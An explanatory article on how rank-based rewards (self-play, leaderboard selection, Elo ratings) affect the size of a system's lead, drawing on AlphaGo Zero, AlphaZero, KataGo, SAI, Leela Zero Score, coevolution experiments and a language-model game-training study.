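# Training on rank against rivals: how self-play and leaderboard selection affect the size of a system's lead

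## What a ranking signal rewards and what a lead is

Rank-based training is a group of methods in which an AI system improves, or is chosen for release, by beating a rival. The rival may be a copy of the system, another answer from the same model, or a competitor's model on a public leaderboard. All of these methods use a rank-based reward, a training signal that depends on how a system compares with its rivals and not on a fixed scale of quality. The reward is like first place in a race, which goes to the fastest runner present even if the whole field is slow, rather than a spelling test score, which doesn't depend on who else takes the test.

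The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it only on games against itself, as they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The winner of each game received a reward of +1 and the loser −1, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty. The reward therefore didn't distinguish a program slightly better than its rivals from one that was vastly better, provided both won. Yet after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had taken months to train and had beaten Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. This result alone doesn't show whether the reward for winning produced such a large lead or something else about the training did.

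### Where rank becomes a signal

AlphaGo Zero learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's parameters so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. Developers save the parameters at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Go is a zero-sum game, which means that the two players' rewards always add up to zero.

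Self-play is training in which a system plays against itself or earlier versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look ahead, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would alone. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger. This cycle ran for 4.9 million games over about three days. Apart from the rules, the result of each game is the only outside information about quality that enters the loop. This appealed to Silver and Hassabis (2017),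 who wrote in DeepMind's announcement that human knowledge is sometimes too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

Language models don't usually play games whose rules determine a winner. Developers can check a mathematical answer automatically, but there is no correct answer to a request for a travel plan. A common workaround is to have a second language model, the judge, score each answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that these scores stop being useful as the model improves, because its answers become more alike, the judge puts nearly all of them between, say, 0.8 and 0.9, and the random variation in its scoring is about as large as the real differences. They illustrate this with a single example query, which shows that the problem can happen but not how often. They instead have the judge compare answers two at a time, and they reward each answer according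 to its rank. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar method, also on the view that relative judgments tend to be steadier than absolute scores.

*ArenaFlow* (2026) converts ranks within a group of answers into rewards. The best answer gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the rest are evenly spaced in between, so five answers get 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The average reward is 0.5 however good or bad the answers are, and the best answer gets 1 whether it is far better than the runner-up or barely better.

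With a leaderboard, a developer can select for rank without training on it, by building several candidate models and releasing the one that places highest. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a well-known leaderboard platform where members of the public compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The votes don't directly change any model's parameters, but if a developer keeps whatever rises in the ranking and discards the rest, the ranking still shapes what the developer builds next.

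These rivals improve at different rates. In self-play, the opponent improves as fast as the system because it is the system or a recent version of it. Answers sampled from one model also improve together. On a leaderboard, the rivals improve as fast as other companies can improve them.

### Turning wins into ratings

To say how far ahead one system is, researchers need a scale, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. An Elo rating is a number fitted to match results so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. If *d* is the first player's rating minus the second player's, the predicted chance that the first player wins is

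P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*GenAI Arena* (2024), a voting platform for models that generate images and other content, gives the example of a model rated 1200 against one rated 1100. With this 100-point gap, the higher-rated model's expected score under the Elo formula is about 0.64.

| Rating gap | Chance that the higher-rated player wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
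| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

The statistics behind Elo's chess ratings are older than the ratings themselves. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces them to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered the idea in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, every player has a positive strength, π, and player *i* beats player *j* with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Writing each strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by π_i gives the Elo formula. Each additional 400 points of rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten.

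The main difference between Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings is that a traditional Elo system adjusts ratings as results come in, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Chatbot Arena began with Elo and moved to a rescaled Bradley–Terry score, which has a firmer statistical basis.

The formula predicts well when its assumptions hold. In an internal tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program whose training started from human games, reached 4,858. The 327-point gap implies that AlphaGo Zero should win about 87% of its games against AlphaGo Master. In a separate 100-game match with two-hour time controls, AlphaGo Zero won 89.

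Still, a rating gap is easy to misread. Only differences within one group of players are meaningful, so adding 1,000 points to every player would change no prediction, and ratings from different groups aren't comparable. Draws also make gaps harder to interpret, since they usually count as half a win. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) played AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, against the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a gap of only 100 points. At Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, a gap of about 70 points. The two leads are similar, even though AlphaZero lost no games in the chess match and two in five at Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that frequent draws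 compress the rating scale in chess.

As *The Leaderboard Illusion* explains, the Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the comparisons are an unbiased sample and that they link every model to every other, directly or through a chain. It assumes that strength is a single number, which rules out cases where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

### Four ways of being better

People call a system "far ahead" based on quite different measurements, and a designer has to distinguish at least four of them.

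The winning margin is the number of points by which a player wins a single game. In May 2017 AlphaGo Master won the first of three games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. It also won the other two games, and it had already beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. The half-point margin was a poor measure of its lead because a program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing from winning by more.

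The lead, or capability margin, is how far a system's ability exceeds that of its strongest rival. The usual estimate is the gap between their ratings, which depends heavily on the rival chosen. AlphaGo Zero's rating was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee's but only 327 above AlphaGo Master's. AlphaGo Master was the strongest existing rival, so the lead was 327 points. The larger gap mostly reflects how much Go programs had improved between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. A lead can also shrink while both systems improve. If a system gains 200 points and its strongest rival gains 300, the lead falls by 100 points.

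A fixed outside test measures a system's ability with a score that doesn't depend on who else takes the test. For a Go program, one such test is how often it predicts the move a human professional played. A fixed test can show progress that a ranking doesn't show, as when all the competitors improve together, but it helps only if it measures what the designer cares about.

Worst-case performance is how well a system does against the strategy that damages it most. Game theorists call that strategy a best response, and they use how much it can gain to measure a player's exploitability, or how open the player is to attack. Ratings don't measure this, because they summarise results only against the opponents a player has faced. For example, someone who always plays rock will have a perfect record if every opponent so far has played scissors, even though anyone could beat them every round by playing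 paper.

In AlphaGo Zero's experiments, these measurements ranked two networks in opposite orders. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design on human expert games. It predicted human moves with 60.4% accuracy on a standard test set, better than any earlier published result. It was better than the self-play network at predicting both human moves and the winners of games between human professionals. But the self-play program was beating it at Go within the first 24 hours of self-play training, so a developer who chose between them by prediction accuracy would have chosen the weaker player. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have found a way of playing that differs in kind from the human one, which would explain why skill at predicting humans was a poor guide to playing strength. Neither the prediction scores nor the games between the two programs measure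 how AlphaGo Zero would do against an opponent built specifically to find its weaknesses.

### Two opposed expectations

One view is that a ranking signal stops rewarding improvement once a system reliably beats its rivals. A system that wins 99 games in 100 has almost nothing left to gain, and under the Elo formula another 100 points of strength would win it fewer than one extra game in every two hundred. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in training. The usual learning algorithms follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the reward. Against a much weaker fixed opponent, the win rate is so close to its maximum that the gradient all but vanishes. Leaderboards give a similar reason to stop, since a system can rank first by any margin. On this view, rank-based training should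 produce systems strong enough to beat their rivals reliably, but not much stronger.

Balduzzi and colleagues make the opposite case in the same paper, arguing that a ranking signal drives improvement without any fixed limit because the rivals improve too. In self-play the opponent is never much weaker, so the win rate stays near 50%, and an extra 100 points of strength would raise it to 64%. Each gain then produces a stronger opponent, which restores the incentive to improve. The system's lead over its training opponent stays close to zero, but its lead over everyone outside the training loop can become enormous, even though the reward doesn't depend on how it performs against them.

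AlphaGo Zero seems to support this second view. Its rating rose smoothly over the three-day run, and a later run of 40 days and 29 million games produced the program that beat AlphaGo Master. But the later run also used a network about twice as deep, so longer self-play doesn't explain all of the improvement. Games also limit how much a player can improve. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, and two perfect players would have nothing more to learn from each other. Finally, the argument assumes that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that this fails in games where strategies can beat each other in a circle.

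Both sides can accept the same formula. They disagree about what the opponent does while the system improves. The designer largely decides that in self-play, but a developer at the top of a leaderboard can't decide what its competitors do. The ranking gives that developer a strong reason to keep improving if the nearest competitor is 20 points behind and gaining, but very little reason if the gap is 400 points.

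## Deciding what counts as a win

How quickly that reason to improve fades follows from the Elo formula. Suppose that a system trains against an opponent that doesn't change, and let *d* be the system's rating lead over it. If *x* stands for 10^(−d/400), the chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + x) and the chance of losing is 1 − P = x/(1 + x). Differentiating P with respect to *d* gives

dP/dd = (ln 10/400) · x/(1 + x)² = (ln 10/400) · P(1 − P)

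The reward for one more rating point is therefore proportional to the chance of winning multiplied by the chance of losing. It is largest, at 0.14 percentage points of win rate, when the two sides are equally rated, and shrinks as either pulls ahead. The table shows the effect of 100 extra points. The last column is an estimate of how many games the old and new versions must each play against the opponent for the difference between their win rates to reach twice its standard error, a common minimum for telling a real difference from luck.

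| Lead before the improvement | Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in percentage points | Games needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 64.0% | 14.0 | about 100 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | about 375 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.4 | about 3,300 |

An 800-point lead makes it hard for a learning algorithm, as for a tester, to distinguish two versions of a system, because both get the same reward in nearly every game. Making a win worth ten points instead of one wouldn't help, because the random variation between games would also grow tenfold. The designer can bring in opponents that improve along with the learner, or change what counts as a win so that a lopsided match still helps distinguish the versions.

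### Why winning programs give away points

The same flattening happens within a single game, where AlphaGo may choose a certain win by half a point over a certain win by ten. Irpan (2016) points out that the margin doesn't enter AlphaGo's calculation at all, correcting a common description in which AlphaGo gives up a bigger win for a more likely one.

Giving up some of these points does make the win safer. After AlphaGo beat Ke Jie by half a point, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that it takes the path it estimates to be most certain (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017). But a program can also give up points without making the win safer, because all its good moves have win probabilities near 100%. This habit wasn't visible in AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol a year earlier because they all ended in resignation before scoring.

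Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, measured the effect on a small 9×9 board. AlphaGo wasn't publicly available, so they used Leela Zero, an open-source program that closely follows AlphaGo Zero's design. Leela Zero played 200 games as White against a deliberately weak opponent and won them all. Their own program, SAI, won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent in a setting that favours large wins. Two strong amateurs then scored 20 wins by each program without knowing which program had played which. Leela Zero won these games by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found suboptimal moves by the winner in nine of Leela Zero's games and two of SAI's. Anyone judging strength by the quality of those endgames would have preferred SAI, although Leela Zero hadn't lost a game.

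Slack moves are sometimes harmful, though, because a smaller margin leaves less room for a later mistake, as Spight notes in the forum thread *Possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) report in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that such moves occasionally lose an advantage. The risk depends on how reliably the program plays once it is ahead, and a half-point lead is enough for one that almost never misjudges a simple endgame.

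The curve is just as flat at the losing end. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf describes how AlphaGo's play collapsed in its fourth game against Lee Sedol once its chance of winning had dropped. It made threats that Lee could easily refute, and these lost points or used up future opportunities. When almost every move probably loses, a win-or-loss signal gives a program little basis for choosing the one that keeps the game close.

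### Training on the score

One remedy is to reward the winning margin, so that every point counts whether the program is ahead or behind. Until recently, most Go programmers believed that this didn't work. Their argument, explained in an earlier *SAI* paper by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, was that a search that averages scores can choose a small chance of a huge win over a large chance of a narrow one.

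Suppose a safe move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Its average score is +0.4. A risky move wins by 20.5 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5, for an average of +4.9. A program that maximises its average score takes the risky move and loses most of its games.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had published evidence for the belief, so they trained such a program. They modified Leela Zero to play on a 9×9 board and replaced the win-or-loss target with the final score, divided by 81 so that it lay between −1 and 1. The network learned to predict this number, and the search used it to compare moves. They also removed resignation and a shortcut that ended a game as soon as passing would win it, since a program that maximises its score should keep playing while it can still gain points.

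In each training cycle, the current best network played 2,000 games against itself, and the researchers trained a new network on the games from recent cycles. The new network then played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won at least 55%. Promotion depended on the number of wins, not their margins, so the process selected networks for winning even though it trained them for score. The researchers enlarged the network whenever progress stalled. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a promotion, and they reached that point after 1.4 million self-play games.

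The training produced a competent player, but a much weaker one than SAI, which learns from wins and losses. Because ratings based only on a program's own promotion matches are too high, Pasqualini and colleagues played 14 networks from the run against 32 SAI networks with known ratings. From about 200,000 games onwards, Leela Zero Score was roughly 1,500 Elo points below SAI at the same stage of training. It would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI's strongest network, according to the Elo formula.

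The estimate of one in 5,600 is an extrapolation, and probably too pessimistic. The best Leela Zero Score network won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3,000. Based on that result, the formula predicts that it would win only about 5% against one rated about 3,500, but it won 15.5%. Its true chance against SAI's best network may therefore be much higher than estimated, though still very small.

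The best network also lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors. Ten of the games used the same amount of search as the matches against SAI, and five used fifty times as much. The network's only win was in one of those five. It lost several games in which it had held a clear advantage. In balanced positions where it could have settled for a narrow win, it repeatedly tried to extend its score and overreached so badly that it lost. It also avoided sacrificing a few stones for a better final result. The argument about average scores predicts the overreaching, although a weak player can overreach for other reasons too.

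It is hard to say how much of the 1,500-point gap comes from the reward, because the study compares only one run of each program and the runs differed in other ways. SAI's run had no promotion test, smaller networks, and extra inputs describing features of the position, such as stones close to capture. It also included games that started from the middle of other games. Some of these differences probably helped SAI, though the smaller networks probably didn't.

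A single run also can't show whether an idea is bad or just badly tuned. SAI's first runs on a 7×7 board fell short of ordinary win-or-loss training, and the turning point came only at the ninth, when the researchers simplified how they chose the starting positions of extra games. If they had stopped after one run, they might have concluded that their method weakened play. Leela Zero Score shows only that one reasonable attempt at training on the raw score ended far behind. Showing that the reward caused the gap would take several runs with each reward, using the same network, inputs and training games.

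### Adding a limited reward for points

The Go program KataGo keeps the reward for winning and adds a smaller one for points. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a game that ends with a score difference of *s* the total value

±1 + c · (2/π) · arctan((s − s₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, *b* is the width of the board and *c* is a weight, which Wu set to 0.5 for the first two days of training and to 0.4 afterwards. Before each move, the program sets *s₀* to its network's current estimate of the score. The arctangent is steep near zero and flattens on both sides, so the reward rises almost in proportion to small improvements on that estimate but rises little further for very large ones.

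The formula determines how much win probability KataGo will give up for extra points. With *c* at 0.4 on a full-size board, scoring one point more than expected is worth about as much as 0.7 percentage points of win probability. Ten extra points are worth about 6, and no improvement on the expected score, however large, is worth more than 20. In the earlier example, the safe move is ahead by 1.0 in the win-or-loss term. The score term ranges only from −0.4 to 0.4, so it can offset at most 0.8 of that lead, and KataGo would choose the safe move.

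Moving *s₀* matters most in positions that are already won. If the curve stayed centred on zero, a 60-point lead would fall on its flat part, and the program would gain little by protecting those points. Centring the curve on 60 puts the lead on the steep part, where gaining or losing a point has a larger effect.

KataGo became very strong with this limited reward for points. In a match with equal amounts of search, it won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, after using about a fiftieth as much computing power in training. (Opponents trained specifically to attack KataGo have since beaten it.) Wu added the reward to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. He made many other improvements at the same time and didn't test a version without the reward, so his results don't show whether it contributed to KataGo's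 strength.

One of Wu's experiments is easy to mistake for that test, but it changed what the network had to predict and left the reward alone. KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. Without these predictions, its rating after about two days of training was 1,139 instead of 1,329. Wu's explanation is that the final ownership of each point gives a hint about which part of the board went wrong, and a loss alone does not.

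### Changing the target score

SAI keeps the simple win-or-loss reward but asks how the chance of winning would change if a player received bonus points. Its network models that chance as

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(m + x)))

Here *m* is the predicted final lead, including komi (the points White receives for moving second), and *x* is the number of bonus points. A negative *x* is a penalty, so P(−5) is roughly the chance of winning by more than five points. β sets how steep the curve is and rises as the outcome becomes clearer.

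With β at 1, a player ahead by ten points has a 99.995% chance of winning. Giving away a point lowers that chance by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the search can barely detect the mistake. With an imaginary ten-point penalty the game is even, and giving away the same point lowers the chance from 50% to 27%.

Each game has only one result, which isn't enough to fit both *m* and β. The researchers therefore branched some games by taking a position from the middle of a game, changing the komi so that the network rated the position as even, and having the program play on. These branches made up about a third of the training games and trained the network on lopsided positions under many different komi values.

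Two settings, λ and μ, control how strongly SAI pursues points during play. Its search averages the win rate over a range of imaginary point bonuses or penalties, and λ and μ set the ends of that range. A value of 0 means no bonus or penalty, as in the real game, and a value of 1 means the bonus or penalty that would make the current position even. SAI plays only to win when both are 0, but when both are 1 it treats every position as even and tries to gain every point it can.

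Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on three strong networks without retraining them. The table averages their results over the three networks and, for win rates, over both colours. The margins come from games that SAI won as White.

| Setting | Win rate against the same network playing only to win | Win rate against a weak network | Average winning margin against the weak network |
|---|---|---|---|
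| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 49.6% | 97.2% | 7.5 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 34.4% | 93.1% | 16.6 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 22.2% | 70.5% | 31.2 points |
| λ = 1, μ = 0, used only when SAI estimates its chance of winning at over 50% | 45.1% | 95.9% | 23.5 points |

This is cleaner evidence about chasing points than the Leela Zero Score run, because the networks stayed the same and only the goal of the search changed. Full pursuit of points lowered the win rate even against a weak opponent, and cut it by more than half against an equal one. Restricting it to positions where SAI was ahead prevented most of this drop, since a program that is behind but evaluates the position as if the game were even will overestimate its chances. The three networks varied a good deal, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

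A moderate λ sometimes helped SAI win from far behind. In games where the weak network began with two extra stones and SAI received 6.5 points of komi, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increased the win rates of two of the strong networks from under 5% to 12% and 22.5%. It made no noticeable difference to the third.

Bonus points can also counter the shrinking reward for strength. The strong networks won 97% of their even games against the weak one, but only 64% when they had to overcome a six-point penalty. If the Elo formula still holds under such a handicap, a small gain in strength raises the win rate about eight times as much with the penalty as without it, because P(1 − P) rises from 0.03 to 0.23. The penalty makes a weak opponent informative again, but it also changes the skill under test from winning to winning by more than six points.

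SAI won all three of its games against Hayashi Kozo, a 6-dan professional. Its developers had turned off its pursuit of points for the match because their priority was to win, and they noticed some slack moves as a result.

### Ranking an outcome among recent outcomes

With KataGo's reward, a designer must decide how to weigh extra points against safety. Schmidt and colleagues avoid this by asking only which of two outcomes is better. They keep a record of recent self-play games, and a player's reward is the fraction *f* of those games whose outcome was worse for the same side. The method works for any outcomes that can be ranked, such as a fast win, a slow win, a draw, a slow loss and a fast loss.

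The reward for a given outcome changes during training. A win in 30 moves might beat 90% of the record early on. Once the program regularly wins in 20, the same game might beat only 60%, so the program has to keep improving to get the same reward. Since the network can't simply learn to predict a changing reward, it predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss and the number of moves remaining. The program then uses the current record to convert these predictions into a value.

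A program rewarded only on rank won't necessarily put winning first. Suppose that half of the recent games were wins and half losses. A narrow win then has a rank of about 0.50 and a narrow loss 0.49, while a crushing win might have 0.95 and a crushing loss 0.05. A plan that wins narrowly 90% of the time and otherwise loses narrowly averages 0.50. A plan that wins crushingly 60% of the time and otherwise suffers a crushing loss averages 0.59, so it is rewarded more even though it loses four times as often.

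Schmidt and colleagues also tried a version with a bonus for winning. They imagine pairing each game with every game in the record to form two-game matches. A player who wins both games gets full credit, but one who wins only one game and wins the match on the quality of the outcomes gets a fraction α of that credit. At α = 1 this is the plain rank reward, and at α = 0 only winning counts. At α = 0.5, the narrow plan in the example scores higher, 0.60 to 0.57. The drawback is that the designer again has to choose a number.

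The researchers tested both versions on a simple game in which two chess kings on a 3×9 board each try to reach the opposite end or capture the other. Perfect play is known, so they could measure each program's mistakes against a perfect opponent. The program trained only on winning and losing spent a long time making moves that kept a theoretical win but delayed it until the game reached its move limit and counted as a draw. Even at the end of training, it didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions. The program trained with the plain rank reward learned slowly at first, because there was no record to compare with, but then quickly learned to play well. With the winning bonus, training was faster early on but then stalled for a while. A hand-tuned reward for speed also led quickly to perfect play.

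The scoring gave more credit for faster wins and slower losses, which favoured the programs that had trained for speed. Still, the missed wins were real failures, and they show that slack moves can keep a program from winning when there is a deadline. It is unknown whether the rank reward works in a game as complex as Go. Schmidt and colleagues suggested trying it on games with scores but didn't report any such tests.

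### Choosing a reward

When only the result matters, a plain win-or-loss reward is the natural starting point. It needs no tuning, AlphaGo Zero was trained with it, and SAI's developers went back to having their system play only for the win when it faced a professional. Its main weakness is needing opponents who can still win some games.

Training on the raw score makes sense when each point is worth the same to the user, as when the points are money. The risky move in the earlier example is then the right one, even though it loses more games. For a system that will be ranked by its wins, the results from Leela Zero Score and SAI's settings are evidence against training on the raw score.

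KataGo's mixture suits a designer who wants tidy play and can say how much safety to give up for a point, because the weight *c* limits what the program will risk. SAI's curves are more flexible, since one trained network can play for a win or for a large margin, with or without a handicap. But the designer has to run branched games and get them right, which took the SAI team several attempts. The rank reward is attractive where outcomes have an order but no natural scale, though it has only been tested on a toy game and probably needs the winning bonus.

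A designer who doesn't want to reward the score can still train the network to predict it. Of the uses of the score described here, this one has the most direct evidence of making a program stronger. Without its score and ownership predictions, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same rating.

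## Keeping opponents close enough to learn from

With a plain win-or-loss reward, an opponent that never changes is useful only until the learner outgrows it, whereas the learner's latest copy stays evenly matched. A rough calculation shows how much this matters over a long run. Suppose that a system's rating rises at a speed proportional to P(1 − P), where P is its chance of winning. Against its latest copy, P stays at 0.5 and the rating climbs steadily. Against a fixed opponent that starts out equally strong, the time needed to build a lead of *d* points is proportional to

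10^(d/400) − 10^(−d/400) + 2 · ln(10) · d/400

The first term dominates once the lead is large, so each further 400 points takes about ten times as long as the previous 400. In the table, one unit is the time the system takes to gain its first 100 points against a copy of itself.

| Rating points gained | Time against a fixed opponent | Time against the latest copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1 |
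| 200 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 800 | 47 | 8 |
| 1,200 | 440 | 12 |

In practice, progress against a copy also slows, because improvements get harder to find as play gets better. The calculation omits this to isolate the effect of the opponent.

The same formula applies to a learner that starts behind. If its fixed opponent is 800 points stronger, it needs 47 units to catch up and makes most of that progress at the very end. A much stronger opponent can therefore be as poor a training partner as a much weaker one.

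### AlphaZero's lead over programs it never trained against

AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version found so far. AlphaZero instead kept a single, continually updated network and used its latest parameters for both sides of every training game. Silver and colleagues trained separate networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, each starting from random play. None of the networks played an outside program in training, but the researchers tracked their ratings alongside those of strong existing programs.

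| Game | Outside program | Training steps before AlphaZero overtook it | Share of the 700,000-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion | 300,000 | 43% |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion | 110,000 | 16% |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee | 165,000 | 24% |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, Elmo after less than two and AlphaGo Lee after eight. These times are short partly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating its games.

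Overtaking Elmo did not change the training, because the reward did not depend on Elmo. The network kept playing itself for the remaining 84% of the run, then beat Elmo by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. That score of 91% corresponds to a lead of about 400 rating points. If the network had been training against Elmo, its reward for further improvement would by then have fallen to about a third of its peak.

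Nothing in the training directly rewarded this lead. It arose because the opponent kept improving and because the skills that beat a copy of AlphaZero at shogi also beat Elmo. That overlap in skills is a property of shogi, and a designer can't assume it elsewhere.

The sizes of these leads also depend on how they were measured. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did, so the matches at one minute per move favoured it more than faster games would have. Its lead over AlphaGo Lee comes only from comparing ratings, because its Go match was against AlphaGo Zero.

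### When one side wins everything

Many training methods pit two different learners against each other instead of using self-play, and one learner can then pull ahead of the other. In an early example from 1990, Danny Hillis evolved sorting programs together with lists that were hard to sort. As the programs improved, the lists were supposed to get harder. Researchers call the problem-solvers in such pairs hosts and the problems parasites, terms borrowed from biology.

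Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the Fittest*, show what can go wrong in a deliberately simple simulation. It has 25 hosts and 25 parasites, each a string of 100 bits that starts as all zeros. The more ones an individual has, the better it is. In each generation, every individual meets five opponents from the other population, and scores 1 for having more ones, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for having fewer. The size of the difference doesn't affect the score. To pick each parent of the next generation, the program draws two individuals and takes the one with the higher score. Each bit of the offspring has a 0.5% chance of mutating.

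Changing how one side's bits mutate can make the game easier for that side. With a bias of 0.5, a mutating bit is equally likely to become a one or a zero, so without selection a population would settle at about 50 ones. When both sides had this bias, both climbed all the way to 100, with competition alone accounting for the other 50.

In another run, the parasites had a bias of 0.75 and the hosts 0.25. Both sides still improved at first, reaching about 50 ones by generation 150. Then the parasites pulled so far ahead that every parasite had more ones than every host it met. All the parasites scored 1 and all the hosts scored 0, so selection within each population became random, which is called disengagement. From then on only mutation changed the populations, and they drifted to the levels their biases favoured, 75 ones for the parasites and 25 for the hosts. The hosts lost half of what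 they had gained, and they never caught up because the two populations were drifting apart.

The parasites finished this run with a lead of about 50 ones, whereas the evenly matched populations finished with no lead. But the parasites had only 75 ones, compared with 100 in each of the evenly matched populations, even though mutation was more favorable to the parasites. Judging the two runs by the size of the lead would therefore mean choosing the failed one.

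One remedy is to stop paying the stronger side for crushing victories. If *x* is the share of its contests that a parasite wins, a method called reduced virulence gives it a reward of

f(x) = 2x/v − x²/v²

The designer sets *v* between 0.5 and 1, and the reward is highest when *x* equals *v*. At *v* = 1, more wins always earn more. At *v* = 0.5, a parasite that wins half its contests gets the full reward of 1, and one that wins them all gets nothing. Because the right *v* is hard to know in advance, a later version, autonomous virulence adaptation (AVA), automatically lowers *v* when a population's average score is above 0.56 and raises it when the average is below.

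Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge propose substitution of the fittest, a simpler method with no settings to tune. It measures the gap δ between the two populations' average scores and replaces individuals in both populations whenever the gap grows. In the trailing population, copies of the best individuals replace the worst. In the leading population, copies of the worst replace the best to hold it back. The number replaced is δ^(1/δ) times the population size, so in a population of 25, one individual is replaced at a gap of 0.3 and seven at 0.5.

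The tests covered 50 combinations of biases, with 50 runs for each. Substitution of the fittest prevented disengagement in every run for 38 of the combinations, while AVA did so for only 12. But the hosts did no better with substitution, reaching 100 ones in at least 40 of the 50 runs for 20 combinations, compared with 21 with AVA. Well-matched opponents preserved the selection signal, but they couldn't make up for mutations that mostly turned the hosts' ones back into zeros.

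The comparison is a little unfair to AVA, because its developers had tuned it for shorter runs and a narrower range of biases. Substitution of the fittest can't repair complete disengagement. If every parasite scores 1 and every host 0, neither population has better or worse individuals to swap. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge tried the method only on bit strings, and they warn that it might itself cause disengagement in more realistic problems because it can remove a whole group of leaders at once.

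### Fixed opponents for language models

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed opponent also limits what a learner picks up outside the game, which bit strings can't show. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on tic-tac-toe, one by self-play and the other against a fixed expert opponent, and then tested both on six games. In the competitive games, the test opponents were strong game-playing programs. The table lists the score for moving first, then the score for moving second, on a common scale where higher is better. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, has only one score.

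| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained against a fixed expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (the trained game) | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Leduc Hold'em (a larger poker game) | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

Training against a fixed expert produced the better tic-tac-toe player. This may partly be because the tests also used expert opponents, similar to those that version had trained against. Self-play did better at Connect Four and both forms of Hanabi. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fixed-opponent training overfits, meaning the model learns habits that work only in the setting it trained in. The poker results don't fit this conclusion well. The expert-trained version did worse moving first but better moving second, and its average over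 the two positions was higher than self-play's at Kuhn poker and about the same at Leduc Hold'em.

A second pair of models, trained on Kuhn poker, gave a more extreme result. The model trained against a fixed expert did slightly worse than the other even at Kuhn poker, and it scored exactly zero on all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this strategic mode collapse, but the zeros could also mean that the model had stopped producing legal moves, which would be a different failure from learning a narrow strategy. With only two games used for training, the results can't show how often training against a fixed opponent fails this badly.

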